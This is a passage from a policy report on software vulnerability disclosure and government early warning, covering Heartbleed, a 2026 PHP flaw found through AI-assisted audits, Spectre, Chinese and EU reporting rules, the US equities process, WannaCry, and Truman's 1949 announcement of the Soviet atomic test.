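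Knowing what to look for does help. In October 2011 a university laboratory in Budapest alerted Symantec to Duqu, a spying program. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere recognised it as nearly identical to Stuxnet and concluded that whoever wrote Duqu had either written Stuxnet or had access to its source code.

A government can expect security companies to find a weapon that spreads widely, and to explain it faster once they have seen a similar one, but it cannot rely on them to find a weapon that stays inside a few buildings. Even Symantec's count of 100,000 infected computers included only machines that could reach the internet, which left out the control systems at Natanz.

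## Protecting systems after a flaw becomes known: Heartbleed

Iran waited months for foreign companies to explain what had probably broken its centrifuges. The fix for Heartbleed and an explanation of the flaw came out within hours of each other on 7 April 2014, and attackers could use both to work out how to exploit it. Two days later, an estimated two million web servers were still vulnerable, and most of their operators had received no advance warning.

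### A reply longer than the request

OpenSSL is a free library that web, mail and database servers use to encrypt connections. In March 2012 its developers released a version that added a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back.

Suppose a browser sends the word "bird" and gives its length as four bytes. The server stores the word in memory, then copies four bytes into its reply, starting where the word is stored. An attacker sends the same word but gives its length as 65,535 bytes, the largest number the length field can hold. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one, so the server copied "bird" and the next 65,531 bytes of its memory into the reply. Those bytes might include another visitor's password, or the private key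 that proves the server's identity. The attacker could not choose what came back but could repeat the request as often as they liked. The fix added a check that discards any request whose stated length exceeds its real length.

Censys' *Heartbleed Bug Health Report* states that attackers could read this data "invisibly". Web servers ordinarily log requests for pages, but heartbeats belong to the encryption layer underneath, and an attacker could send one before the encrypted connection was complete, without requesting a page. The attack did not crash the server either. Only someone who had recorded the raw network traffic could look for an attack afterwards, so most operators had to decide how much to repair without knowing whether any data had been stolen.

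### Seventeen days of private knowledge

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, put together a timeline from the participants' announcements and press accounts.

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw, and Google patches its own servers |
| 31 March | CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, hears privately and patches |
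| 1 April | Google tells OpenSSL's core developers |
| 2 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, finds the flaw independently |
| 3 April | Codenomicon tells Finland's National Cyber Security Centre |
| 4 April | Akamai, another carrier of web traffic, hears privately and patches |
| 6 April | OpenSSL tells several distributors of the Linux operating system |
| 7 April | The Finnish centre tells OpenSSL, which publishes the fix at 17:49 UTC |

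The Finnish centre is the only government office in the timeline. It had four days' notice before publication, including a weekend, and all four had passed by the time it reached OpenSSL. The developers had already known of the flaw for six days, but they learned from the centre that a second group had found it, and so decided to release the fix.

A few favoured companies received early notice. Red Hat, Debian and some other distributors had less than a day's warning. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none, so their customers had to wait for a patch after the attack was public. Durumeric and colleagues think the hasty, poorly coordinated disclosure delayed patching.

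On 11 April Bloomberg News reported, citing two unnamed people, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this the same day, saying that the NSA had learned of the flaw only when it became public. The White House added that its process for deciding whether to disclose flaws favoured disclosure.

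If Bloomberg's sources were right, the NSA must have found the flaw within about four weeks of 14 March 2012, when the first release containing it came out. That is quick, but possible for an agency that reads new encryption code as it appears. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic recorded on three American research networks and a decoy server, and found no attempt to exploit the flaw before 7 April 2014. This is evidence against mass scanning, but the recordings covered only parts of the two years, and an intelligence agency would more likely have picked a few targets. The denial was specific and Bloomberg published no document to contradict it, so it is probably true. In that case, an American company knew about the flaw for 17 days while the American government did not.

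### How many sites were vulnerable

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning for the flaw on 9 April, 48 hours after disclosure. They sent each server an empty heartbeat, which only a flawed server answers. The answer contains only harmless padding, so the test did not read anyone's memory. They tested the million most popular websites and, every eight hours, a random 1% of all public internet addresses.

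By then many sites had already patched, so the share of sites initially exposed has to be estimated. The estimates range from 24% to about 55% of popular sites that offered encryption. The upper limit comes from the 60% of these sites that still supported heartbeats, 91% of which ran server software known to be affected. For the lower limit, the researchers used older survey data on sites that supported newer encryption standards, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the heartbeat. These were 32.6% of the sample, and 72.7% of them ran affected software.

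The biggest sites repaired the flaw quickly. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and none after 48. Among the top million sites, the share of encrypted sites that were still vulnerable fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, mostly in the first two weeks. Kudelski Security (2014) scanned the whole internet on four consecutive days and found that the number of vulnerable servers fell 17%, from 1.76 million on 10 April to 1.47 million on 13 April.

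Ten networks, most of them belonging to web hosting companies and cloud providers, contained more than half of the vulnerable servers. When three hosting companies patched their systems on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. A government with a list of those networks could have achieved more by phoning their operators than by issuing a general warning, although some of the companies were abroad and had no obligation to cooperate.

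### Changing the locks

A patched server was still at risk if an attacker had already copied its private key. The key goes with a *certificate*, a file that lets browsers confirm they have reached the real site. To be safe, an operator had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate and have the old one revoked.

Most vulnerable sites patched the flaw, but few also replaced their keys and revoked their old certificates. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had patched a month later, but only 10.1% had replaced their certificates. Of those that had, 14% kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. Overall, about 8.7% of the vulnerable sites had a new key and 1.9% had revoked the old certificate.

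The scans covered only the slower operators, since the quickest had finished before scanning began. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) counted all the vulnerable certificates among the top million sites and found that after three weeks over 73% had not been reissued and over 87% had not been revoked. This was a better response than the scans showed, but still a poor one. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, which suggests that people were doing the work by hand.

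This reluctance arose because nobody could show most operators that they had lost a key, and because revoking certificates in bulk is expensive. Browsers have to download lists of revoked certificates, and after CloudFlare revoked its customers' certificates, one issuer's list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. CloudFlare estimated that the extra traffic cost about $400,000 a month.

### Telling people which machines

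Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues ran an experiment on operators who had not finished patching. A scan on 24 April found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded the 56% that were devices such as printers, firewalls and cameras, which administrators probably could not patch at the time. They randomly divided the contacts for the remaining networks into two groups and emailed each contact a list of its vulnerable machines, the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May.

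After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one listed machine, compared with 26.8% of the group that had not yet received the email. The ratio of those figures gives the usually quoted "47% increase", which includes recipients who had patched only some of their machines. Both groups reached about 57% within a couple of weeks of their emails, but because everyone had received one by then, the experiment cannot show how many would eventually have patched without one.

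The 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had all heard of Heartbleed and had done some repairs before the email came. Most said that their own scans must have missed the vulnerable machines or that they did not directly control those machines. This small sample suggests that publicity had already made operators aware of the flaw, and that they now needed a list of the addresses that were still vulnerable.

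### Canada closed its tax site, and Washington asked permission

The Canada Revenue Agency shut its online tax services late on 8 April, about a day after disclosure and in the middle of the filing season. It restored them on 13 April and extended the filing deadline to 5 May. On 14 April it announced that someone had used Heartbleed to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers over six hours. Police arrested a 19-year-old student within days.

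The data was stolen before the shutdown, within the first day after the flaw became public. Three or four days' warning would have given the agency time to act even without an official patch, because engineers could have rebuilt OpenSSL with heartbeats switched off. The shutdown still made sense, because attack attempts multiplied over the following days and the agency could not have known from its ordinary logs how much data it was losing.

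In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security had to ask civilian agencies one by one for permission to scan their systems for the flaw, and its officials later told Congress that unclear laws had caused unnecessary delays. Meanwhile, researchers at the University of Michigan were scanning a sample of the whole internet, presumably including federal addresses, without asking permission. Two of the operators they emailed questioned whether this was legal. The university could go ahead because no law clearly forbade the scans, but the department held back because it lacked clear legal authority.

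On 3 October 2014, almost six months after Heartbleed became public, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to let the Department of Homeland Security scan their public-facing systems regularly. In an emergency, the department could scan without asking first. Agencies also had to give it lists of their internet addresses. A law passed that December let the department issue binding orders, and in May 2015 it ordered agencies to fix critical flaws found by its scans within 30 days. None of these powers required new technology or much money, so an official could have asked for them before Heartbleed, but it probably took an emergency to get the agencies to accept them.

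### Paying the maintainers

OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and one person worked on it full time. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have found Heartbleed. On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. A dozen technology companies each promised $100,000 a year for three years, and part of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

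Funding arrived after Heartbleed, and most of it went first to OpenSSL, the project that contained the flaw. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, had its first external security audit in years only in 2024. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the audit, but budget limits narrowed what the auditors could examine, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes PHP's security as the work of a small group of volunteers and contractors.

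### PHP, October 2026

While fixing a problem the 2024 auditors had reported, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of a more serious one. If a request used up PHP's allowed memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. In theory, an attacker could use this to run their own programs on the server, which is more dangerous than reading its memory. Nobody found a way to do it, and each possible fix could have broken other software. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that the fix was delayed because the security team, which worked by consensus, could not choose between the options. It calls the delay a "structural failure" of both resources and decision-making, so more money alone might not have prevented it.

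AI-assisted audits settled the question in 2026. After a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July under an OpenAI programme and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and on 24 August another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to attack. The Foundation made the fix its top priority and planned to publish it on 22 October with the fix for a second, related flaw. In the meantime, the largest web hosts received patches in confidence.

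The flaws stayed secret until about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when their identification numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user later admitted breaking the embargo by accident, unaware that there were any restrictions. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, which others copied before Calif deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged. Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard shipped the repaired version to its own customers, so attackers could study the fix while everyone else waited for it.

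Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the company's decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. But Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). One early attempt does not show that Chainguard had good evidence at the time, and its decision protected its own customers while putting everyone else's at greater risk. Still, the embargo provided less protection than its participants believed. The general release came at 13:40 UTC, less than 23 hours after the leak.

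Governments reacted at once. Britain took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff patched them (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). Japanese banks went offline too. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

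On the day of the release, CISA had seen no exploitation but told organisations to patch. On the evening of 26 October, it added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave civilian agencies until Thursday 29 October to patch them. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) took the listing as confirmation of successful attacks, but CISA's label also covers failed ones. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency would not say which it had seen. By then, two security companies had announced successful attacks and withdrawn the claims. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. If that is right, the flaws seriously damaged a few targets, even though the expected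 mass attacks never came.

In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) attributes this to the early distribution of patches and to the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Which steps had become faster?

| Step | Heartbleed, 2014 | PHP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second group finds the flaw | 12 days after the first | Same day (OpenAI), 13 days (Wiz) |
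| Maintainers release a fix | 6 days after the report | 71 days after the working attack |
| First recorded attack attempt | 21 hours after disclosure | 4 days before the patches |
| Big hosts get the fix early | A handful of companies | Most of the largest |
| Deadline for US civilian agencies | No binding order | 8 days after the patches |

Turning a suspicion into a working attack became much faster. PHP's developers had failed to do it in 2024, whereas Calif did it 12 days after starting its audit. The evidence that rival groups now find the same flaw sooner is weaker. OpenAI's report arrived on the same day as Calif's, but Calif was working under OpenAI's own programme, so the two reports may not have been independent. Wiz's 13 days are about the same as Codenomicon's 12.

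The PHP flaws took far longer to fix than Heartbleed, which needed only one extra check, because they were in code that handles memory and errors, which nearly every request uses. AI may also have added to the maintainers' work. Between July and the October release, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated earlier ones or described problems it could not reproduce. AI tools helped sort the reports, but people made every decision and worked on every patch.

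Governments became faster at giving orders, and CISA no longer had to ask each agency for permission to check its systems. It is less clear that governments knew what software their systems ran. Greig notes that nobody could say how many federal systems used PHP, and CISA was still urging organisations to make inventories after the patches were out. The date when any government first learned of the flaws is also not public, so its lead time remains "unknown".

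The last part of the repair may not have improved at all. The October patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them ran versions too old to receive the patches. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Those who did patch in October had to patch again after PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of the seven came from an incomplete repair of the first flaw.

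## Rules on who tells the government about a flaw

Finland's government learned of Heartbleed early only because a Finnish company chose to report it. American law did not require Google to tell any government office, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that Google did. How early a government learns of a software flaw therefore depends on who must report it, to whom and how fast. Rules on what the recipient may do with the report also matter, because some governments use flaws to spy.

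### Spectre and Meltdown: Huawei knew first

In June 2017, Google's security researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM about flaws in most modern processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown. A processor saves time by guessing which instructions it will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces of the data it read stay in the cache, a small, fast memory. A malicious program can work out what is in the cache by timing its own reads, and so recover another program's passwords or keys.

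Google gave the companies 90 days, according to MacRumors (2018), and Digital Trends reports that it later extended the deadline. The press reported the story about a week before the agreed date, and the companies went public on 3 January 2018. Intel told US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, the same day, after the first press reports.

SecurityWeek reports that the companies that answered questions from the House of Representatives had not told US-CERT or CERT/CC in advance. According to MeriTalk, Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that one company, IBM, had contacted the US government before 3 January. Both accounts can be true, because the House had not written to IBM and Thune did not say which office IBM had contacted.

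Thune's committee also confirmed that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei had known before the announcement, CyberScoop reports. Witnesses told the committee that Chinese companies had probably passed the warning to their government, and that nobody has a good way to coordinate a worldwide repair without China finding out, according to Defense One (2018). The claim that the companies passed on the warning was an inference, but a reasonable one, because Chinese law obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work.

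Intel said it had not told the government because it saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws and did not expect them to affect industrial control systems. The first reason is weak, since a warning is most useful before attacks start. The companies seem to have chosen whom to tell based on who could help fix the flaws. Huawei sold equipment that needed fixing, while the US government mostly used such equipment.

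Because of their silence, CERT/CC had no time to study the flaws, and in its first public note it advised readers to replace their processors. It soon advised installing updates instead. With an earlier warning, agencies could have tested early versions of the updates, planned for slower machines and given the public correct advice, though they still could not have patched before the updates existed.

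### China's two-day rule

In July 2021 three Chinese authorities issued rules that took effect on 1 September (Duan and Xie, 2021). Vendors must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still describes the deadline as current law, and as covering network operators too. The ministry passes the reports to a police information centre and to China's national response team, CNCERT/CC. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless the vendor and the ministry agree, and they may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the vendor.

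The rules faced their first prominent test within three months. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to keep logs. If an attacker could get a program to log a certain line of text, Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. The flaw became public on 9 December, and the ministry said it learned of the flaw that same day from a source other than Alibaba. Later that month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months.

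A report within two days would have given the ministry 13 days before publication. It is less clear whether Alibaba broke the rules. Article 6, as reproduced in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only "encourages" outside finders to report flaws, and Alibaba had found this one in someone else's software. But Alibaba also sold services that used Log4j, so the ministry could treat the flaw as one in the company's own products. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated Log4j in 2022, found that the engineer had followed accepted practice by reporting the flaw to Apache. Other Chinese companies almost certainly saw that following accepted practice was not enough.

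The main worry abroad is that China uses these flaw reports for attacks. B2B Cyber Security describes a report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in which researchers suspect that the ministry's database supplies Chinese hackers with zero-days. The researchers found that CNCERT/CC's partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to an increase in zero-day attacks from China. Neither the Atlantic Council nor Microsoft has publicly traced an attack to a specific flaw report, so the evidence shows only that spies could see the reports and had a motive to use them. That still gives foreign companies reason to be careful about what they tell Chinese partners.

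### The EU's 24 hours

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting and of severe security incidents. According to Hogan Lovells, the duty began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on the market. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies' disclosure was mainly voluntary before then.

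The clock starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation or incident. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, gives the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

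The manufacturer files one report through an online platform and selects a national response team, usually the one in the country where it makes its main cybersecurity decisions. The team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally receive the report at the same time, and the team forwards it to other countries where the product is sold. In exceptional cases the team may delay forwarding it, on grounds that the European Commission specified in December 2025. A manufacturer can also ask that ENISA see only part of a report at first.

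In an October 2023 open letter, more than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft of the Act. They argued that a collection of unpatched flaws, shared among dozens of agencies, would attract spies and thieves. They wanted reporting delayed until a fix was public and a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack. The final Act lets national teams delay sharing reports, but its reporting articles contain no such ban.

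Limiting reports to exploited flaws keeps that collection small, but it also means that governments hear about flaws late. If the Act had been in force in 2014 and 2017, it would not have required anyone to report Heartbleed or Spectre during their embargoes, because nobody knew of any attacks. When a flaw does qualify, attackers have already used it, so the lead time to first hostile use is negative. A report can still protect later victims, who far outnumbered the first in the study by Bilge and Dumitraş.

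It is too early to tell whether the reports help anyone patch sooner. The day before the duty began, Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported that only three in ten companies were prepared. The platform opened on time, but companies had to type each report into a web form, and a report sent to the wrong country's team could be invalid. Balling's *Bundestag stimmt über Gesetzentwurf zur Cybersicherheit ab* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament scheduled its vote on the national law to implement the Act for 15 October, five weeks after the duty began. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, in the German government's first assessment, the reporting process was running but there were gaps in testing bodies and capacity.

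Fines may matter more from December 2027, when the Act, as adopted in 2024, begins to allow fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for failing to report. Organisations that maintain open-source software also have no duty to report until then, according to Markovic.

### When the government finds the flaw itself

Government agencies also find or buy flaws and must then decide whether to tell the vendor. The United States makes this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. The process grew out of a cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008, and agencies agreed on the procedure in February 2010. The policy was secret until the government released a censored copy in 2015, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it.

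The White House gave its first detailed public account of how it decides whether to disclose flaws on 28 April 2014, three weeks after Heartbleed. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would not serve national security, but that giving up the practice entirely would mean losing intelligence. He listed nine questions he wanted agencies to answer when they proposed to keep a flaw secret, including how much the internet's core systems relied on the faulty product, how likely others were to find the flaw, and whether the agency could use it briefly before disclosing it.

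A public charter followed in November 2017. It put ten departments and agencies on a review board, with the NSA as its secretariat. Once an agency submits a flaw, the secretariat has one business day to tell the others, and they have five to respond. If they disagree, they have seven more to settle the matter before it goes to the board, which can decide by majority vote. If the decision is to disclose, the government should tell the vendor about the flaw within seven business days. A disputed flaw could therefore take 20 business days to reach the vendor, even if the board decided instantly.

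The criteria cover the danger to users, including whether they would install a patch, and the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. The board must also consider relations with industry and other countries. If it keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

The biggest loophole is an exception for agreements with foreign partners and private sellers. A company that sells an agency a hacking tool can insist on secrecy or not explain how the tool works. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency that wanted to avoid the review would have a reason to buy tools on the same terms.

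Outsiders can't judge how well the process works from the published numbers. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. In 2025 the government released its first public annual figures, which showed that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but not how many it kept secret.

### WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One, EternalBlue, could take over a Windows computer through its file-sharing service without the user doing anything. The Washington Post, citing former officials, reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft.

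Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England, and that all the infected health organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

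This case supports both sides of the argument about keeping flaws secret. Users had 59 days to install the patch, so slow patching was the immediate cause of most infections. But the NSA warned Microsoft only after it had lost control of the tool. If it had done so years earlier, the patch would have been on far more computers by 2017. The NSA's defenders can reply that five years of intelligence was very valuable (one former official compared using the tool to "fishing with dynamite"), but outsiders can't check this.

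Theft was not the only risk. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using public records of flaws, put the yearly rate of independent rediscovery at 15 to 20%. If the yearly chance p stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years is

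1 − (1 − p)^5

which comes to 25% at the RAND rate and 56 to 67% at the higher ones. The two studies measured different kinds of flaws, and the stockpile is probably closer to what the NSA keeps. Even so, a one in four chance is high for a flaw in nearly every Windows computer.

None of Daniel's nine questions was about how well the agency could guard its tool. An agency that has already lost tools should have to answer that question before it keeps another such flaw secret. It is unknown whether EternalBlue ever went through the review, although the dates suggest the 2010 policy should have covered it.

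### Is early notice worth the risk?

The four arrangements differ mainly in what sets off a report.

| Arrangement | Who reports | What they report | First recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practice in 2017 | Anyone who chooses to | Whatever they choose | Their choice | None |
| China since 2021 | Vendors | Flaws in their products | Industry ministry | 2 days |
| EU since 2026 | Manufacturers | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | National team and ENISA | 24 hours for a first warning |
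| US equities process | Federal agencies | New flaws they find | NSA secretariat | As soon as practicable |

The best argument for telling a government early is that it runs systems nobody else can protect. A few days' warning of Heartbleed might have prevented the theft of data from Canada's tax agency. This argument holds only if the government can do something before the patch arrives, so it is much weaker for Spectre, where agencies could do little except prepare.

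Critics worry most about leaks. The theft of the NSA's tools shows that even an agency that specialises in secrecy can fail to protect its secrets. But companies leak too. News of Spectre got out early although hardly any government office had been told, and a forum user caused the PHP embargo to fail in 2026. Adding government offices to an embargo therefore increases an already considerable risk, probably by a little for one office and by a lot for offices in 27 countries.

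The evidence that governments use reported flaws in cyberattacks is circumstantial for China, and there is little public evidence either way for the EU. The NSA used EternalBlue for years, but it did not learn of the flaw it exploited from a company's confidential report. An American company might still hesitate to report a flaw to any office that shares information with the NSA. The government would give up little by promising not to use such reports for attacks if it had no plans to do so.

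Mandatory reporting can also lead companies to share less. In 2025 Microsoft stopped giving early samples of attack code to security companies in countries, including China, that required them to report flaws to their governments. It did so after attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of a leak from its early-warning programme. China's rule therefore left Chinese defenders with less warning time. The evidence that mandatory reporting leads researchers to report fewer flaws is weaker, and Alibaba's suspension is only one case.

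On balance, the case for early notice is strongest when a flaw threatens systems the government runs and officials can take precautions without a patch. The report should then go to a defensive office that is barred from passing it to the intelligence services. None of the arrangements above quite does this. A government could start without a new law by committing in writing to how it will use what companies report.

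Anyone judging a reporting rule, including one for AI developers, could ask:

1. What starts the clock: finding the flaw, seeing an attack, or having a fix?
2. Can the office that receives the report protect anything before a patch exists?
3. Who else sees the report, and may any of them use it for spying or attack?
4. How much would a thief gain by breaking into the place where the reports are kept?
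5. Could someone who tells the vendor first, in good faith, be punished for it?
6. If the government keeps a flaw secret, who outside the agency using it can overrule that decision, and when do they look at it again?

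## Deciding what to tell the public: 1949, 1957 and 1964

Once a government has a warning, it must decide whether to tell the public. In 1949 American leaders announced a Soviet nuclear test before Moscow did, and in 1964 they announced a Chinese test before it happened. They had more notice of the Sputnik launch in 1957 than of either test, but did little to prepare the public for it.

### Ten days of argument

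In *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, Wellerstein (2021) writes that Truman was at first inclined to keep the Soviet test secret in September 1949, to avoid a panic among Americans and their allies. AEC chairman David Lilienthal and other advisers talked him out of it. They expected the Soviets to announce the test soon anyway, and thought the United States would look better if it spoke first and seemed calm.

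Truman still waited, for reasons that George Elsey, a White House aide, recorded in notes now published with the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949). About ten days before the announcement, the defense secretary and others told Truman that the scientists were sure. The military wanted to release the news immediately, but Truman held it back, partly to be certain and partly because Britain was about to devalue the pound, on 18 September, and he thought two shocks at once would be too much. He also refused to let the AEC tell Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. If the notes are right, the outside panel's review added little delay, because Truman would have waited until after the devaluation anyway.

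Others wanted Truman to wait longer. On 21 September his press secretary, Charles Ross, said that an announcement would dramatise the situation and that Americans, who were facing possible strikes, had about all the bad news they could stand. He added that Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the British foreign minister, Ernest Bevin, also opposed announcing it yet (Savage 1949, *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff (Savage)*).

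Drew Pearson's column *Truman Unmoved By Britons On A-Bomb Story* reported that a British official flew to New York on the last evening to argue with Acheson, and suggested leaking the news to a newspaper so that Americans would absorb it less suddenly. Pearson also wrote that some American officers wanted silence, because they could watch the Soviets better if Moscow did not know it had been found out. That claim conflicts with Elsey's notes, though the armed services may have disagreed among themselves.

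The officers had a point, because disclosing a fact also shows a rival what you know and makes him ask why you are telling him now, as the historian Michael Gordin explains in a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010). But people in several laboratories and three governments already knew the secret, so it would probably have leaked within weeks.

The State Department used the delay well. On the afternoon of 19 September, the day before the outside panel reported, its planning chief, George Kennan, asked four colleagues to draft answers to the questions people would ask. They worked until eleven that night, checked their answers with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and gave Ross a copy two days later in case Truman suddenly made up his mind. When they got two hours' notice of the announcement on 23 September, their answers were ready to go to the cabinet and embassies.

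### What Truman said, and what he left out

Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, said that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." He did not say when or where in the country it happened, how he knew, or that it was a bomb. The rest of the statement reassured the public and renewed the call for international control of atomic energy. He said that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account, which was true of an eventual Soviet bomb but not of one as early as 1949.

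Newsday and Acheson both went beyond the careful wording that same day. Newsday's front page read "Reds Have Atom Bomb: Truman". Acheson told reporters that the news should surprise nobody and that he assumed the Soviets had a weapon, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949). The defense secretary refused to say when or where the explosion had happened.

The detection method stayed officially secret for many years, but outsiders soon made good guesses. *Foreign Radio Reactions to the President's Statement About an Atomic Explosion* (1998), a CIA digest from the days after the announcement, lists instruments that measure radioactivity in the air among the broadcasters' guesses. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson said on television that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb. Wellerstein points out that this also gave away the method, since only radioactive debris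 could have revealed the plutonium. Soviet spies learned it anyway. Truman's refusal to explain did him little harm, because few people outside Moscow doubted him, but it probably did not protect the method for long.

### How people took the news

Burr writes that Stalin and his colleagues were probably stunned, because they had not known that anyone could detect the test. They had wanted secrecy to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme. The Soviet news agency, TASS, replied that large construction projects required a lot of blasting, and that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* describes crowds listening around loudspeakers in Moscow squares, obviously elated. American officials answered the 1947 claim by saying that their instruments would have detected any earlier explosion.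 Regular flights had begun only that April, but the Navy's pond samples from Alaska supported the officials' account.

The CIA's digest of foreign reactions reported little alarm but "great seriousness". Most commentators assumed that the Soviets had the bomb, that everyone had expected it eventually, and that the United States was still ahead. In Washington, Senator Millikin said "There goes your Russian atomic bomb" when thunder over the Capitol startled members of the Joint Committee, who were hearing the news behind closed doors.

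The calm was real, but it did not settle what to do next. Truman had announced no new action except the call for international control, and three leading atomic scientists immediately said that was not worth discussing with Moscow. In the absence of a new policy, people promoted plans of their own. Gordin describes how the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss used the test to argue for the hydrogen bomb, which they already wanted. That debate was secret until Senator Johnson, in the same television appearance, mentioned work on a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki.

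The Washington Post put his remark on its front page on 18 November. Truman later told Lilienthal that there had been so much talk since then that he had to go ahead with the bomb. Wellerstein thinks the leak probably did force Truman's decision. But the National Security Council had recommended building the bomb, so Truman may have been giving Lilienthal, who opposed it, a reason that was easier to accept than the real one.

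### Sputnik: reassurance from the wrong position

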